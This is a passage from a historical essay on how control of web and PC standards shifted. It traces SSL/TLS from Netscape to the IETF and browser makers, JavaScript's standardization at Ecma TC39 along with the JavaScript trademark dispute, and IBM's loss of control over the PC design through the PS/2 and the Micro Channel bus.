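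Kemp (1996), a participant, had understood that Netscape itself planned to make the HMAC change in its next version. In December, Dierks presented ten changes to the working group. *TLS WG Minutes* (Thayer and Zamick, 1996) describes most of them as very minor clarifications. Some members disagreed until Jeff Schiller, the IETF's security director, warned that the IETF could disband a group that made no progress. The evidence from 1996 supports Dierks's later account of the name better than his account of the technical changes, although a sound change could also have helped appearances.

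Netscape obtained a patent on SSL before the IETF published TLS 1.0 in January 1999. The patent worried participants in 1997, and Weinstein (1997), in *Re: Netscape SSL Patent*, promised that Netscape would do "whatever it takes" to let TLS go forward. America Online acquired the patent when it bought Netscape. In 2012, America Online agreed to sell Microsoft more than 800 patents and a subsidiary, which The Next Web (2012), citing another outlet, identified as Netscape. Silicon UK listed the SSL patent among America Online's Netscape patents at the time, so Microsoft, Netscape's old rival, may well have ended up with it.

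### Fox's argument

Barbara Fox, who had negotiated for Microsoft, later used SSL as a case study in the economics of standards. *Internet TAO* (Fox, 2002) compares internet standards to treaties. Firms that adopt a standard implicitly agree to develop all future versions through the standards process, so whoever leads that process holds a valuable asset. Economic theory predicted that Netscape, which owned the SSL franchise, would keep leading that process in the IETF.

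Instead, Fox argues, Netscape gave up its "sovereignty" as soon as SSL became an IETF standard. It had no economic incentive to develop the protocol further, so the specification froze in 1996, and anyone could take it over. Individuals can submit drafts to the IETF, so trying took almost no resources. SSL could verify users as well as websites, but issuing a certificate to every user had proved too expensive, so shops relied on passwords. Fox's idea was that a newcomer could add a form of identification that worked like a credit card, with competing issuers under a shared brand.

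Fox wrote in a personal capacity but still worked at Microsoft, which might benefit from the claim that its old rival, Netscape, had abandoned a vital standard. However, Fox also argued that a revived SSL could threaten investment in central login services such as Passport, which Microsoft was selling.

Netscape seems to have given up control over revisions to SSL earlier than Fox thought. *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Freier, Karlton and colleagues, 1996), the first TLS draft, had four authors, two of them at Netscape. The title page of the October 1997 draft names only Dierks and Allen (1997), both of Consensus Development, at a time when Navigator still had more than half the market. Netscape therefore began to lose control over revisions before it lost its lead, and this followed from the terms it had offered in 1995. The timing fits Fox's point about incentives, since any improvement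 Netscape paid for would have helped Internet Explorer equally.

Fox was nearly right that the protocol had frozen, since TLS 1.0 differed little from SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.1 did not appear until 2006. Netscape's lack of interest is only one possible reason. In May 1996 Karlton predicted that the group's choice of protocol would not be permanent. Yee (1996) was less optimistic, expecting a large installed base of browsers and servers to make each later change difficult.

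Writing a draft was easy, but getting it through the IETF was much harder than Fox implied, since most individually submitted drafts expire unpublished. The people who eventually revised TLS were not newcomers.

| Version | Published | Version number in the data | Main authors or editors | Leading browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 3.0 | Freier and Karlton (Netscape), Kocher (independent) | Navigator |
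| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 3.1 | Dierks and Allen (Certicom, which had bought Consensus) | Internet Explorer |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 3.2 | Dierks (independent), Rescorla (own consultancy) | Internet Explorer |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | 3.3 | Dierks (independent), Rescorla (own consultancy) | Internet Explorer |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | 3.4 | Rescorla (Mozilla) | Chrome |

Control of the text passed to individuals who kept working on the protocol as they changed employers. Eric Rescorla, for example, attended the 1996 meeting in Palo Alto for a security firm called Terisa, and was co-chair of the working group by the time of its charter, the IETF's *Transport Layer Security (tls)* (2005). Microsoft took part, but none of its employees edited a version of TLS, even when its browser had most of the market.

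Mozilla, which employed Rescorla while he worked on TLS 1.3, grew out of Netscape's browser code. But it was a separate organisation by then, its browser Firefox had far fewer users than Chrome, and other firms also shaped TLS 1.3. Google had already built a connection method that let a returning browser send data in its first message, and TLS 1.3 adopted the idea.

In 2018 the IETF eventually published Token Binding, a standard close to Fox's project that ties a user's login to a particular browser's TLS connection. Its authors came from Microsoft and Google. Google removed it from Chrome the same year, and few sites ever used it. A rival could write a new standard, as Fox had said, but the leading browser could still keep it from being widely used by not supporting it.

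### The end of SSL 3.0

Browsers kept supporting SSL 3.0 long after TLS replaced it, and retried failed connections with the older protocol. In October 2014, researchers at Google published POODLE, an attack that exploited this. An attacker on the same network blocks the TLS attempts until the browser falls back to SSL 3.0, then copies a block of encrypted data over the block of padding. Because SSL 3.0 does not specify most of the padding, the server cannot detect the substitution, and about once in 256 tries it accepts the message, which reveals one byte of the secret data. TLS 1.0 had already closed this hole by specifying the padding's contents, a change Dierks proposed in 1996, during the period of supposed rubber-stamping and 18 years before most people knew of the flaw.

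Entrust's *SSL vs. TLS* (2019) credits POODLE and a 2016 attack called DROWN with ending browser support for the old versions. Chrome and Firefox turned SSL 3.0 off within months of POODLE, and the IETF prohibited it in June 2015. Browser makers also acted before the IETF on TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced in October 2018 that their browsers would drop both, and the IETF retired them in March 2021.

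### What is left of Netscape's protocol

Every version of TLS still uses Netscape's version numbering in the data it sends. Allen (1996) wanted the document to be called 1.0 because it was the protocol's first time through the IETF, but accepted that the number in the data would probably be 3.1 for compatibility. As Thayer (1996) understood it, the number had to be above 3.0 so that the client and server would prefer the new protocol to SSL 3.0. TLS 1.3 therefore identifies itself as 3.4 in an added field. It puts 3.3 in the old field because too many servers and firewalls reject a number they do not recognise.

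TLS also still separates the handshake from the records, and each record still starts with one byte for its type, two for the version and two for the length. SSL 3.0 used a signal called ChangeCipherSpec to mark the switch to newly agreed keys, and Elgamal defended it against Microsoft's changes in April 1996. The signal has no function in TLS 1.3, but browsers can still send it because some network equipment blocks connections that lack it.

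Most of the cryptography in this framework is new. TLS 1.3 dropped the ciphers of SSL 3.0 and its usual key exchange, which let anyone who later stole a server's private key decrypt previously recorded traffic.

The name SSL has lasted in everyday speech. O'Reilly's *The SSL/TLS Protocol* predicted that people might go on saying SSL "by sheer force of habit", and Entrust, which sold certificates, confirmed in 2019 that they did. BearSSL's developer chose the older name partly because website owners look for an "SSL certificate", and argues that SSL 3.0 is technically much closer to TLS 1.2 than to SSL 2.0. But the name does not mention Netscape, and formal credit is in documents that few customers read, such as the IETF's *The Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Protocol Version 3.0*, a historical record that calls SSL 3.0 a pioneer and the basis for TLS.

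### Who steers web encryption now

The IETF still writes the protocol, but browser makers often decide what websites must do. A small browser could sometimes start a change. *Recent changes to SSL/TLS on the web* (2009), a post on the Chrome engineer's blog ImperialViolet, describes a new instruction that lets a site tell browsers to use only encrypted connections. Chrome's engineers developed it with a PayPal engineer when Chrome was barely a year old, and it later became an IETF standard. Now that Chrome leads the market, Google can act on a larger scale. In 2024 Chrome began using, by default, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, while the IETF's specification was still a draft. The same year Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after a series of compliance failures, and Entrust soon sold its certificate business.

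The CA/Browser Forum sets the rules for certificates. Certificate authorities and browser makers vote separately, and a proposal needs the support of both groups. Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key or outdated information but require more frequent renewals. In 2019 Google proposed a limit of about one year, which the browser makers supported but the certificate authorities voted down. Apple then announced in early 2020 that its products would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the other browser makers followed.

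Apple also proposed the next cut, which the forum approved in April 2025 with no votes against. It lowers the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

A browser maker can influence certificates if it has enough users that websites can't do without them, so influence is not proportional to browser share. Chrome accounts for well over half of web browsing and Apple's Safari for less than a fifth, but iPhone owners are enough to give Apple influence. Firefox has only a few per cent of users, but Mozilla also has influence because Linux distributions and many other programs copy its list of trusted certificate authorities. Mozilla maintains that list in a code library that began as Netscape's implementation of SSL.

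## Who decided how JavaScript changed after Netscape declined?

Netscape offered JavaScript to a standards body while it still led the browser market, as it had done with SSL. The fullest account of what followed is by two participants, Allen Wirfs-Brock and Brendan Eich. Eich designed the language at Netscape. Wirfs-Brock represented Microsoft on the standards committee from 2007, opposed the redesign that Eich championed, and later edited the standard. Because they were on opposite sides of the main dispute, their joint account is less likely to be partisan than a memoir by either of them. By 2011, however, both worked for Mozilla, which is a reason not to rely on their account alone when judging Mozilla's importance.

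### How the first standard was written

In December 1995 Netscape and Sun said they would propose JavaScript to the W3C and the IETF. Neither was suitable, because the IETF dealt with protocols and data formats, and Tim Berners-Lee, who led the W3C, opposed adding a programming language to web pages. By spring 1996 the two companies also feared that Microsoft would dominate any standard for web scripts and push it towards its own language, Visual Basic. Carl Cargill, Netscape's standards expert, steered the project to Ecma, which worked quickly and had once published a standard for Windows programming over Microsoft's objection. Netscape joined as an associate member, which let it take part in one technical committee. Microsoft joined that December as an ordinary member with full voting rights.

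The new committee, Technical Committee 39 or TC39, still maintains the language. Thirty people came to its organising meeting at Netscape's offices in November 1996, and Netscape brought a draft specification. Microsoft's delegate, Robert Welland, thought Microsoft's draft was too poor to hand out but did not want Netscape's to become the sole starting point. A colleague told the meeting that Microsoft's copies were not ready, and Welland rewrote the draft overnight with a friend. The committee chose Microsoft's version as its base text because it was written in Word, which Ecma's editors used, and Netscape's was not.

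Microsoft supplied the text, but this did not give it control over how the language behaved, because web pages already relied on what Netscape's browser did. While building Internet Explorer 3, Microsoft's engineers had tested it on thousands of websites and, wherever the results differed from Netscape's, worked out what Netscape's browser was doing.

A small working group wrote the standard between January and April 1997, with Guy Steele of Sun as editor. Steele asked how the language behaved in obscure cases. When Eich and Microsoft's Shon Katzenberger did not know or disagreed, each tested the case in his own company's implementation. They adopted the behaviour as the rule if the results matched, and otherwise talked until they agreed.

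The group often chose Netscape's behaviour, but not always. For example, JavaScript has an "or" operator, written ||, which checks whether at least one of two values counts as true. In most cases Eich's program returned one of the two values, while Microsoft's returned only "true" or "false". The group chose Eich's approach, and programmers later used it widely as a short way to set default values.

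### Why Eich could not fix ==

The == operator tests whether two values are equal. In Eich's original design, it converts values of different types before comparing them (type coercion), so the number 1 equals the text "1". Users had asked for this, but others found the results confusing. For example, the number 0 equals both the text "0" and empty text, but those two do not equal each other.

Eich removed most of these conversions in JavaScript 1.2, which Netscape was preparing for version 4 of its browser. Developers could label their scripts with a version number, which Netscape hoped would keep old pages working. They found the labels hard to manage, especially on pages that also had to work in other browsers.

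In early 1997 Eich wanted the standard to make == compare values without converting them. Katzenberger argued that it was too late, because the change would break many existing pages, and the group agreed. Netscape shipped the new == anyway, then restored the old one in JavaScript 1.3. In July 1997 Microsoft proposed a separate operator, ===, which compares values without converting them. It became part of the third edition of the standard, and JavaScript still has both operators.

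Netscape had more than half of the browser market at the time, and JavaScript had been public for less than two years. Netscape's loss of market share therefore cannot explain why Eich failed to change ==. Katzenberger worked for a rival, but he won the argument because of pages that people had written for Netscape's browser. Existing pages already limited what Netscape could change while it led the market.

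Eich later called such limits "browser game theory". A browser that breaks existing pages loses users, and site authors cannot rely on a new feature that works in only one browser, so adding it is wasted effort. Eich compared this to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing course alone. A market leader faces the same constraint, though it can still stop a feature from spreading by leaving it out.

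### The second and third editions

Ecma approved the first edition of the JavaScript standard in June 1997. Wirfs-Brock and Eich fairly describe the next two editions as largely based on Netscape's development of the language, but the details they give are more mixed. The second edition, in 1998, mostly made corrections that national standards bodies had asked for. The third, in December 1999, largely combined features that Netscape 4 and Internet Explorer 4 already had, and added some that neither had.

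One addition was a way for programs to recover from errors. Netscape proposed several conditional error handlers followed by a clean-up step, and Microsoft proposed one handler with no clean-up step. The committee adopted Microsoft's single handler and Netscape's clean-up step.

By the end of 1999, web pages relied on Microsoft's browser. That November, Microsoft found that a rule in the final draft of the standard broke several websites, including microsoft.com. TC39 rewrote the rule to match Internet Explorer's earlier behavior, whereas in 1997 it had often settled such questions by following Netscape's program.

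### The failed fourth edition

Eich had left the committee in 1998 to help found Mozilla, a project to develop Netscape's browser as open-source software. Waldemar Horwat took over as Netscape's lead designer and presented "JavaScript 2.0" in February 1999. It added features for building large programs, such as classes (templates for creating objects) and declared types (limits on the kind of value a variable may hold). Some old programs would not run under the new rules, so Horwat expected browsers to include several versions of the language and switch between them.

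Microsoft wanted fewer features, a finished standard by December 2000, and existing programs to keep working. In June 2000 it announced .NET, its new platform for building software, and its delegate Herman Venter wanted to freeze the language to make it work well with .NET. Horwat objected that this would make JavaScript a worse copy of C#, Microsoft's main .NET language, and would sacrifice the flexibility that set it apart.

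Microsoft was winning the browser market and eventually had over 90% of it, but it had little interest in improving a web platform it did not own. It moved its staff to proprietary products that it hoped would replace open web technology. Fewer people came to the standards meetings, and the remaining members suspended work on the fourth edition in July 2003, when Netscape closed. No firm controlled revisions in these years, because Microsoft did not want to make any and Netscape could no longer get them adopted.

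Horwat's drafts had more influence outside the committee. Macromedia drew heavily on them for ActionScript 3, its own version of JavaScript. Its Flash plug-in ran animations and applications in almost every browser. Macromedia joined Ecma in November 2003 to keep the official standard close to ActionScript. In June 2004 Eich, by then Mozilla's chief technology officer, attended his first committee meeting in more than six years, and in September 2005 he became convener of the group in charge of JavaScript.

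Mozilla and Adobe, which bought Macromedia in 2005, led a second attempt at a fourth edition, with help from an engineer at the browser maker Opera and several academics. Eich argued that JavaScript needed a type system to catch mistakes if it was to cope with the large applications developers would write over the next ten years. He thought such a change could happen only once. By September 2007 the group had approved 54 proposals.

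Microsoft and Yahoo opposed the planned fourth edition of the JavaScript standard. Wirfs-Brock, who knew little about JavaScript when Microsoft asked for his opinion in January 2007, concluded that the project would probably fail and would disrupt the web if it succeeded. His managers had little interest in browsers, so he emphasized the risk that ActionScript could become a serious competitor to C#. Douglas Crockford of Yahoo wanted small corrections and better security. In March 2007 the two companies proposed that the committee repair the third edition and develop any new language separately.

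Eich suspected Microsoft of stalling to give its own web application platform, later called Silverlight, time to get established. Wirfs-Brock's account partly supports this. He admits using a commercial argument inside Microsoft, but says he had formed a technical objection first.

The two sides agreed to let Microsoft and Yahoo draft a modest update, "ES3.1", while work on the fourth edition continued. Microsoft and Yahoo had leverage beyond browser share because they were two of only three ordinary members of Ecma that regularly took part. Wirfs-Brock used this to argue that the group no longer had a consensus. Yet in a straw poll that November, all nine organisations present supported continuing the fourth edition, and five of them, including Mozilla, also supported ES3.1.

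The project ended because Adobe withdrew. Its opponents were too few to stop it. In spring 2008 the designers found basic problems in their system for organising large programs, and the draft they released in May was still very incomplete. In late June Adobe told Eich, Wirfs-Brock and Crockford on a conference call that it was moving its staff to other work.

Participants explain the project's failure differently. Adobe's Jeff Dyer and Lars Hansen recalled that opposition was stalling the work and that the project was unlikely to finish. Cormac Flanagan, an academic on the design team, blamed unsolved research problems in the type system and thought the opposition was never fatal. Eich said in August 2008 that the designers had cut important parts because those parts did not suit the web, not to please the opponents. These explanations are compatible, since a project with fewer unsolved problems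 could probably have survived the objections.

At a meeting in Oslo in July 2008, the committee agreed to finish ES3.1 together and then plan a larger edition, code-named Harmony. It also dropped the fourth edition's most troublesome ideas and agreed to base any classes on existing language features.

### The editions of 2009 and 2015

Pratap Lakshman of Microsoft had written an 87-page report on how Internet Explorer departed from the third edition, with tests of the same behaviour in Firefox, Opera and Safari. The ES3.1 group adopted a "3 out of 4" rule, which made any behaviour shared by three of these browsers a strong candidate for the standard. Eich and Katzenberger had used much the same method in 1997, when they compared Netscape's program with Microsoft's.

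The new edition also let programmers switch off some of the language's most error-prone features by starting a script with the words "use strict" in quotation marks. Older browsers ignored this text. Since strict mode only removed features, code that worked in it should also work in browsers that did not support it. The need to keep existing websites working still limited what the committee could change. In August 2009 Apple discovered that one small change broke several of its own sites and NASA's, so the committee dropped the change.

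Ecma approved the result in December 2009 by 19 votes to 2. The committee called it the fifth edition to avoid confusion with the abandoned fourth. IBM voted against it because it lacked decimal arithmetic, which would avoid the rounding errors in sums such as 0.1 + 0.2. An IBM employee had edited the second and third editions and had asked for this feature since 1998, but that was not enough to get it adopted.

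For Harmony, the committee assigned each proposed feature to one member or a small group, known as champions, but all members still had to agree before it went into the standard. In 2011 Dave Herman of Mozilla argued that there should be one JavaScript, with no new versions for programmers to choose between. The committee accepted this, and redesigned or dropped features that would have broken old programs. Wirfs-Brock, who had moved to Mozilla, produced 38 drafts in under four years. The June 2015 edition had 545 pages, more than twice as many as its predecessor.

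| Edition | Date | Official editor and employer | Leading browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | June 1997 | Steele (Sun) | Navigator |
| 2nd | August 1998 | Cowlishaw (IBM) | Navigator and Internet Explorer about level |
| 3rd | December 1999 | Cowlishaw (IBM) | Internet Explorer |
| 4th | Abandoned in 2008 | Horwat (Netscape), then Dyer and Hansen (Adobe) | Internet Explorer |
| 5th | December 2009 | Lakshman, then Wirfs-Brock (Microsoft) | Internet Explorer |
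| 6th | June 2015 | Wirfs-Brock (Mozilla) | Chrome |
| 7th | June 2016 | Terlson (Microsoft) | Chrome |

Netscape's Bill Gibbons edited the working drafts of the standard's third edition, but no Netscape employee was the official editor of a published edition. Since 2014 each proposal has had to pass through a series of stages, and the committee has published a new edition every June. Its meetings grew from 13 people representing 8 organisations in July 2008 to 76 people from 24 organisations in July 2019, so Netscape's successors now have to persuade a much larger group.

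### How much influence came back through Mozilla?

Mozilla inherited Netscape's browser code and employed Brendan Eich, who had designed JavaScript, so it is the best candidate for Netscape's heir on the standards committee. It helped revive the committee's work in 2004, and its employees edited the 2015 edition of the standard and designed important parts of it. In October 2006 Mozilla added several features to Firefox that Eich had borrowed from Python or proposed himself, including new ways to declare variables and unpack lists. Other browsers did not copy them at the time, but the 2015 edition included versions of many of them.

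A blog post of January 2011, in which Eich described the JavaScript he hoped for, makes it possible to check how far his wishes came true:

- The committee adopted his notation for functions that accept any number of values almost exactly.
- It accepted a shorter way to write functions, but replaced his # symbol with an arrow, =>.
- It added modules, which split a program into separate files, in a different form.
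- It left out his unchangeable data records and refused to let programmers drop the parentheses around conditions.

Eich had lost a more important argument in 2008, as the public champion of the fourth edition. Firefox also could not establish a feature alone. It was the only browser to support the committee's extension for handling XML, a data format, and Ecma withdrew that standard in 2015. Google had a similar experience with Dart, which it introduced in 2011 as a better language for the web. No browser adopted it, and Google never included it in a released version of Chrome.

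Mozilla's formal position was weak as well. When TC39 needed a chair in 2008, Eich was ineligible because Ecma required chairs to represent an ordinary member, and Mozilla was a not-for-profit member. Microsoft and Adobe jointly nominated John Neumann instead.

Eich's influence came from the proposals he and his colleagues wrote and from their ability to persuade others. Simcoe and Waguespack found that a well-known name helped authors get a hearing at the IETF. Being JavaScript's designer may have helped Eich in the same way, but nobody has measured this for TC39. Little of his influence can count as influence Netscape kept, since the company had closed and Mozilla set its own aims. But Eich would not have had Mozilla to return with if Netscape had not decided in 1998 to release its code.

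### Who owns the name?

Netscape and Sun chose the name JavaScript to link the language with Sun's Java, although the two designs were only superficially similar. At the first TC39 meeting, the delegates asked Sun to contribute the name to the standard and used "ECMAScript" as a placeholder. Sun refused in 1997. The committee considered sixteen other names, including LiveScript, which Netscape had used before JavaScript. Netscape said it had no legal objection but then declined to transfer LiveScript, and Eich believes it never seriously intended to. In September 1997 the committee settled for ECMAScript.

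The American national standards body soon predicted that no one would call their own version of the language ECMAScript, and it was largely right. Eich later described ECMAScript as "an unwanted trade name that sounds like a skin disease".

Oracle acquired the JavaScript trademark when it bought Sun. In September 2024 Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, a popular program for running JavaScript outside browsers, published an open letter asking Oracle to give up the mark. More than 18,000 people signed it. That November his company, Deno Land, asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US Patent and Trademark Office, to cancel the mark. According to Kanaries' *The JavaScript™ trademark saga, round 4*, Deno Land claims that the word has become generic, that Oracle has abandoned the mark, and that Oracle committed fraud. Slashdot's *Oracle Won't Withdraw 'JavaScript' Trademark,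 Says Deno. Legal Skirmish Continues* reports that Oracle told Deno it would not withdraw the mark voluntarily.

The Board dismissed the fraud claim on 18 June 2025. Deno had alleged that Oracle misled the trademark office in 2019 by submitting a screenshot of the Node.js website as proof that it was using the mark. Dahl wrote in Deno's *JavaScript™ Trademark Update* that the company would not amend the claim, because that would delay the case. Deno's remaining arguments were that the word is generic and that Oracle has abandoned the mark.

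The two sides then began exchanging evidence, starting in September with Deno Land's *Petitioner's First Request for the Production of Documents* (2025). In November Bunch (2025), an attorney at the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, approved an agreement to protect confidential material. On 17 February, the Board's *Motion to Extend Granted* (2026) extended the schedule by another 60 days at Oracle's request and with Deno's consent. Both claims were still undecided at that point.

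The ruling will not change the language itself, because owning the trademark gives Oracle no power over the standard. It may decide whether others in the United States need Oracle's permission to use the JavaScript name for their products. Netscape has no stake in the outcome. Another company owns the name of Netscape's best-known creation, and Eich has received most of the credit for the design.

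### Microsoft's XMLHttpRequest

Microsoft also started a practice that outlived its lead in browsers. In 1997 it released a web version of its Outlook email program. A later release used XMLHTTP, a new feature of Internet Explorer that let JavaScript exchange data with a server in the background. Until then, a page usually had to reload completely to show new information.

Other browsers copied Microsoft's feature under the name XMLHttpRequest. Most developers noticed the technique only when Google used it for Gmail and Google Maps, and in 2005 the designer Jesse James Garrett named it AJAX. Microsoft therefore missed much of the credit, even though Internet Explorer still had most of the market. The feature also worked against Microsoft's hopes of replacing open web technology, because it helped turn JavaScript from a language for small additions to pages into one for whole applications.

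The W3C published a first draft standard for XMLHttpRequest in 2006. The WHATWG, a web standards group that Eich helped form in 2004, now maintains it. Microsoft runs the group with three other browser makers, Apple, Google and Mozilla, so it has a say in revisions but cannot decide them alone.

Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. Since 2015, browsers have offered fetch, a simpler replacement for XMLHttpRequest, but they still support the older feature because many existing pages use it. Its name refers to XML, although pages now mostly use it to exchange data in JSON, a format that Crockford took from JavaScript's notation.

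## Why did the IBM PC design last longer than IBM's control of it?

Netscape offered SSL and JavaScript to standards bodies, but IBM did not do this with its personal computer. Rivals copied the machine on their own initiative. When IBM brought out a new design in 1987 and expected them to pay to copy it, most of them kept building the old one.

### How rivals copied the PC

IBM launched the PC on 12 August 1981. To save time and money, its designers bought most of the parts from other companies. Intel supplied the processor, and Microsoft supplied the operating system, which it could still sell to other manufacturers. IBM itself wrote the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), a small built-in program that lets the operating system use the hardware.

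IBM then published the details in a technical manual. According to *Slot Wars* (Smith, 2022), it did so partly to prevent copies, on the theory that anyone who read the manual and then built a similar machine would infringe IBM's copyright. Rivals avoided infringement by using "clean rooms", in which one team described what IBM's BIOS did and a second team, which had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. Mark Dean, who helped design the PC's expansion slots at IBM, later said that publishing the manual had accidentally created the industry of "clones", as people called the copies.

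Compaq, a new Houston company, released a portable clone of the IBM PC in 1983. Other rivals tried to improve on the PC by giving up some compatibility. The Tandy 2000, for example, had a faster processor and more storage, but many PC programs would not run on it. The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, says that such attempts by Apricot and DEC ultimately failed in the market. Buyers tested compatibility by trying to run the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator, both of which depended on quirks of IBM's hardware.

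IBM's next two models, the PC/XT of 1983 and the PC/AT of 1984, each set a new de facto standard that clone makers soon copied. In 1986 PC Magazine, which had called itself a guide to "IBM personal computers", became a guide to "IBM-standard personal computing". IBM still got credit for the standard, but some business buyers had begun to call it "the MS-DOS standard" or "the Intel standard" instead, according to *IBM's New Flavor* (Maher, 2016).

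In September 1986 Compaq put Intel's new 80386 processor into a machine based on the PC/AT, before IBM had a 386 computer of its own. Newsweek warned that customers might wait for IBM because they feared any other machine would be incompatible. Other manufacturers soon copied Compaq's approach.

IBM had never fully controlled how fast the PC changed. The Chip Letter's *The PC was never a true 'IBMer'*, written by a former IBM employee, points out that the big upgrades came with new Intel processors, whose timing IBM did not decide. IBM at one point owned more than 20% of Intel and had a licence to make Intel's processors, but made little use of the licence.

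### The PS/2 and the Micro Channel

By 1986 the clone makers together earned far more from PCs than IBM did. In April 1987 IBM replaced its whole range with the Personal System/2 (PS/2). All but the cheapest models had a new bus, the Micro Channel.

A bus is the set of shared connections through which a computer's processor and memory exchange data with its other parts. The bus in a PC had a row of slots, and owners added a modem or better graphics by plugging a circuit board, called an expansion card, into one of them. The original PC's bus carried 8 bits of data at a time. The PC/AT's carried 16, and its slots still accepted the older cards. The 80386 processor could handle 32 bits, so most people expected IBM to widen the bus again while keeping it compatible with older cards. IBM's new bus, the Micro Channel, accepted none of them.

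The new bus was faster than the old one, and software could configure its cards, whereas owners of older cards often had to set small switches by hand. But IBM had patented it heavily, so rivals needed a licence to build Micro Channel computers. Maher writes that makers of expansion cards had to pay as well, while *Personal System/2*, a history of the range, says that IBM charged only computer makers. Either way, IBM would have earned money from its competitors' machines and decided how the design developed.

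Many observers expected this to work. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer called the PS/2 "the computer architecture for the next decade", and an analyst at the research firm Gartner said the clone makers would have to match it to keep their corporate customers. Haigh thinks this expectation was reasonable, because clone makers had mostly copied IBM's models faithfully and cut their cost. Their biggest early innovation was squeezing a PC into a 28-pound portable case.

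IBM sold about 200,000 Micro Channel machines in the first six months, 40,000 of them to United Airlines. But 17 months after the launch, 66% of business computers sold each month still used the old bus, and only 20% used the Micro Channel. *How many IBM PCs sold* estimates that IBM sold about 3.5 million PS/2s of all kinds from 1987 to 1989. It argues that the range was not a flop, but its sales didn't keep up with the industry's growth.

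### Why customers stayed with the old design

Compaq's president, Rod Canion, attributed the resistance to the installed base. "You can't dig a hole and bury eight or nine million PCs," he told the New York Times in 1987. Their owners had cards that would not fit a PS/2, and some cards, such as those for collecting laboratory data, were made only for the old bus. This resembles Arthur's lock-in model.

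But the PS/2 also had weaknesses that had nothing to do with compatibility:

- It was expensive. The cheapest model listed at $2,295 without a monitor and the dearest at almost $7,000, and clones with the same processors cost less.
- Few buyers needed a faster bus in 1987, because hardly any disk drives or network cards could use the extra speed.
- The operating system that IBM promised for the new machines, OS/2, was not ready. The high-end models came with 1 MB of memory, but Microsoft's older system could use only 640 KB of it.

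These reasons all pushed customers the same way, so the sales figures cannot show how much of the resistance came from lock-in.

The clone makers' replacement for the old bus provides a partial check. On 13 September 1988 nine companies led by Compaq, including Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Olivetti, announced a 32-bit bus called EISA (Extended Industry Standard Architecture), with support from Intel and Microsoft. Old cards touched only the upper layer of contacts in its slots, while new cards also reached a lower layer, so customers could keep their old cards and add faster ones.

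EISA avoided the compatibility problem and IBM's licence fee, but it did not become the usual bus in PCs either. It was expensive to build, and Smith notes that most cards, such as modems and sound cards, worked well enough without it. EISA sold mainly in servers, the computers that run networks, and IBM eventually made some machines that used it. The old bus remained popular for about a decade after IBM tried to drop it, which suggests that many customers did not need a new one in the late 1980s.

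The two histories disagree about whether IBM had a technical reason to drop compatibility with the old cards. Maher argues that EISA performed about as well as the Micro Channel and so disproved IBM's technical justifications. Smith says that compatibility made EISA slower and a poor fit for graphics cards. If Smith is right, dropping compatibility had technical benefits, but these do not explain why IBM charged rivals to copy the Micro Channel.

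EISA mattered more for weakening IBM's authority over PC design. The Wall Street Journal described it as an attempt to take away IBM's power to set the standard, and Maher dates IBM's final loss of control to the day EISA was announced. The clone makers, led by Compaq, also renamed the old bus from IBM's "I/O channel" to Industry Standard Architecture (ISA), partly to avoid legal trouble over IBM's product names.

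### What rivals took from the PS/2

Rivals adopted the features of the new range that improved a PC of the older design, but not the one that would have replaced that design.

| PS/2 feature | Could a PC of the older design use it? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| VGA graphics, with up to 256 colours on screen | Yes, on an expansion card, which IBM also sold | Copied it quickly |
| 3.5-inch disk drives storing 1.44 MB | Yes, alongside an older drive | Adopted them |
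| Keyboard and mouse connectors | Yes, with new sockets | Adopted them |
| 72-pin memory modules | Yes, on a redesigned main board | Adopted them |
| Micro Channel bus | No, it required new cards | Mostly refused it, though Dell, Tandy and NCR built some machines with it |

The simplest explanation is that a manufacturer could adopt the disk drives, connectors or graphics one at a time, without asking customers to give up anything. VGA also made PCs much better for games by offering a palette of 262,144 colours, up from 64 in EGA, IBM's previous graphics system. The 3.5-inch disk also had support because Apple's Macintosh and Commodore's Amiga already used it.

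The Micro Channel was incompatible with ISA cards and carried licence fees, so its failure does not show which mattered more. PCI (Peripheral Component Interconnect), which Intel designed and which replaced ISA in the 1990s, did not accept ISA cards either. But computers with PCI could also have ISA slots, so customers could keep using their old cards. *Personal System/2* suggests that IBM should perhaps have put one or two old slots in the PS/2. PCI's success makes that suggestion plausible, although by then customers also had more use for a faster bus.

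VGA outlived IBM's lead, but IBM did not control what came next. In 1989 NEC founded the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA) to promote an open successor called Super VGA. IBM introduced its own improved systems, including XGA in 1990, and other firms' later graphics cards had similar abilities. No later system became a common hardware standard as VGA had, and graphics cards stayed compatible with VGA for decades. People also went on calling the round keyboard and mouse sockets "PS/2 ports" long after they had forgotten the IBM computer they were named after.

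### IBM loses first place

IBM lost control of the design several years before it lost its position as the largest manufacturer. According to Dataquest figures reported by Tech Monitor, IBM's share of worldwide personal computer sales was 17.9% in 1989, 13.1% in 1992 and 13.6% in 1993. These figures include computers that were not PC-compatible, such as Apple's, so IBM's share of PC-compatible sales was higher. IBM still ranked first in 1993, but Compaq had risen from 6.1% to 10% in one year.

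Compaq and Apple overtook IBM in 1994. IBM regained second place in 1995, when it shipped 4.8 million machines, according to Tech Insider's *Worldwide PC Market Grew 24 Percent in 1995*. IBM was the third-largest manufacturer in December 2004, when *IBM Prepares to Leave an Industry It Created* (Rash, 2004) reported that it was about to sell its PC business.

Rash quotes the analyst Alan Zeichick, who blamed the PS/2 and OS/2 for eroding companies' confidence in IBM's PC division. The Chip Letter disputes the common view that the PC's openness doomed IBM from the start. It argues that IBM did too little to make its own version distinctive, and that its staff never treated the PC as a true IBM product. Its writer, who joined IBM in 1984, recalls colleagues who seemed to prefer selling one minicomputer, a larger and more traditional IBM machine, to selling a hundred PCs, though this is one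 junior employee's memory of one office. The PS/2 weakens the argument about distinctiveness, because it was very distinctive and still lost IBM ground. The argument is more convincing for the years before 1987, when IBM might have added features without breaking compatibility.

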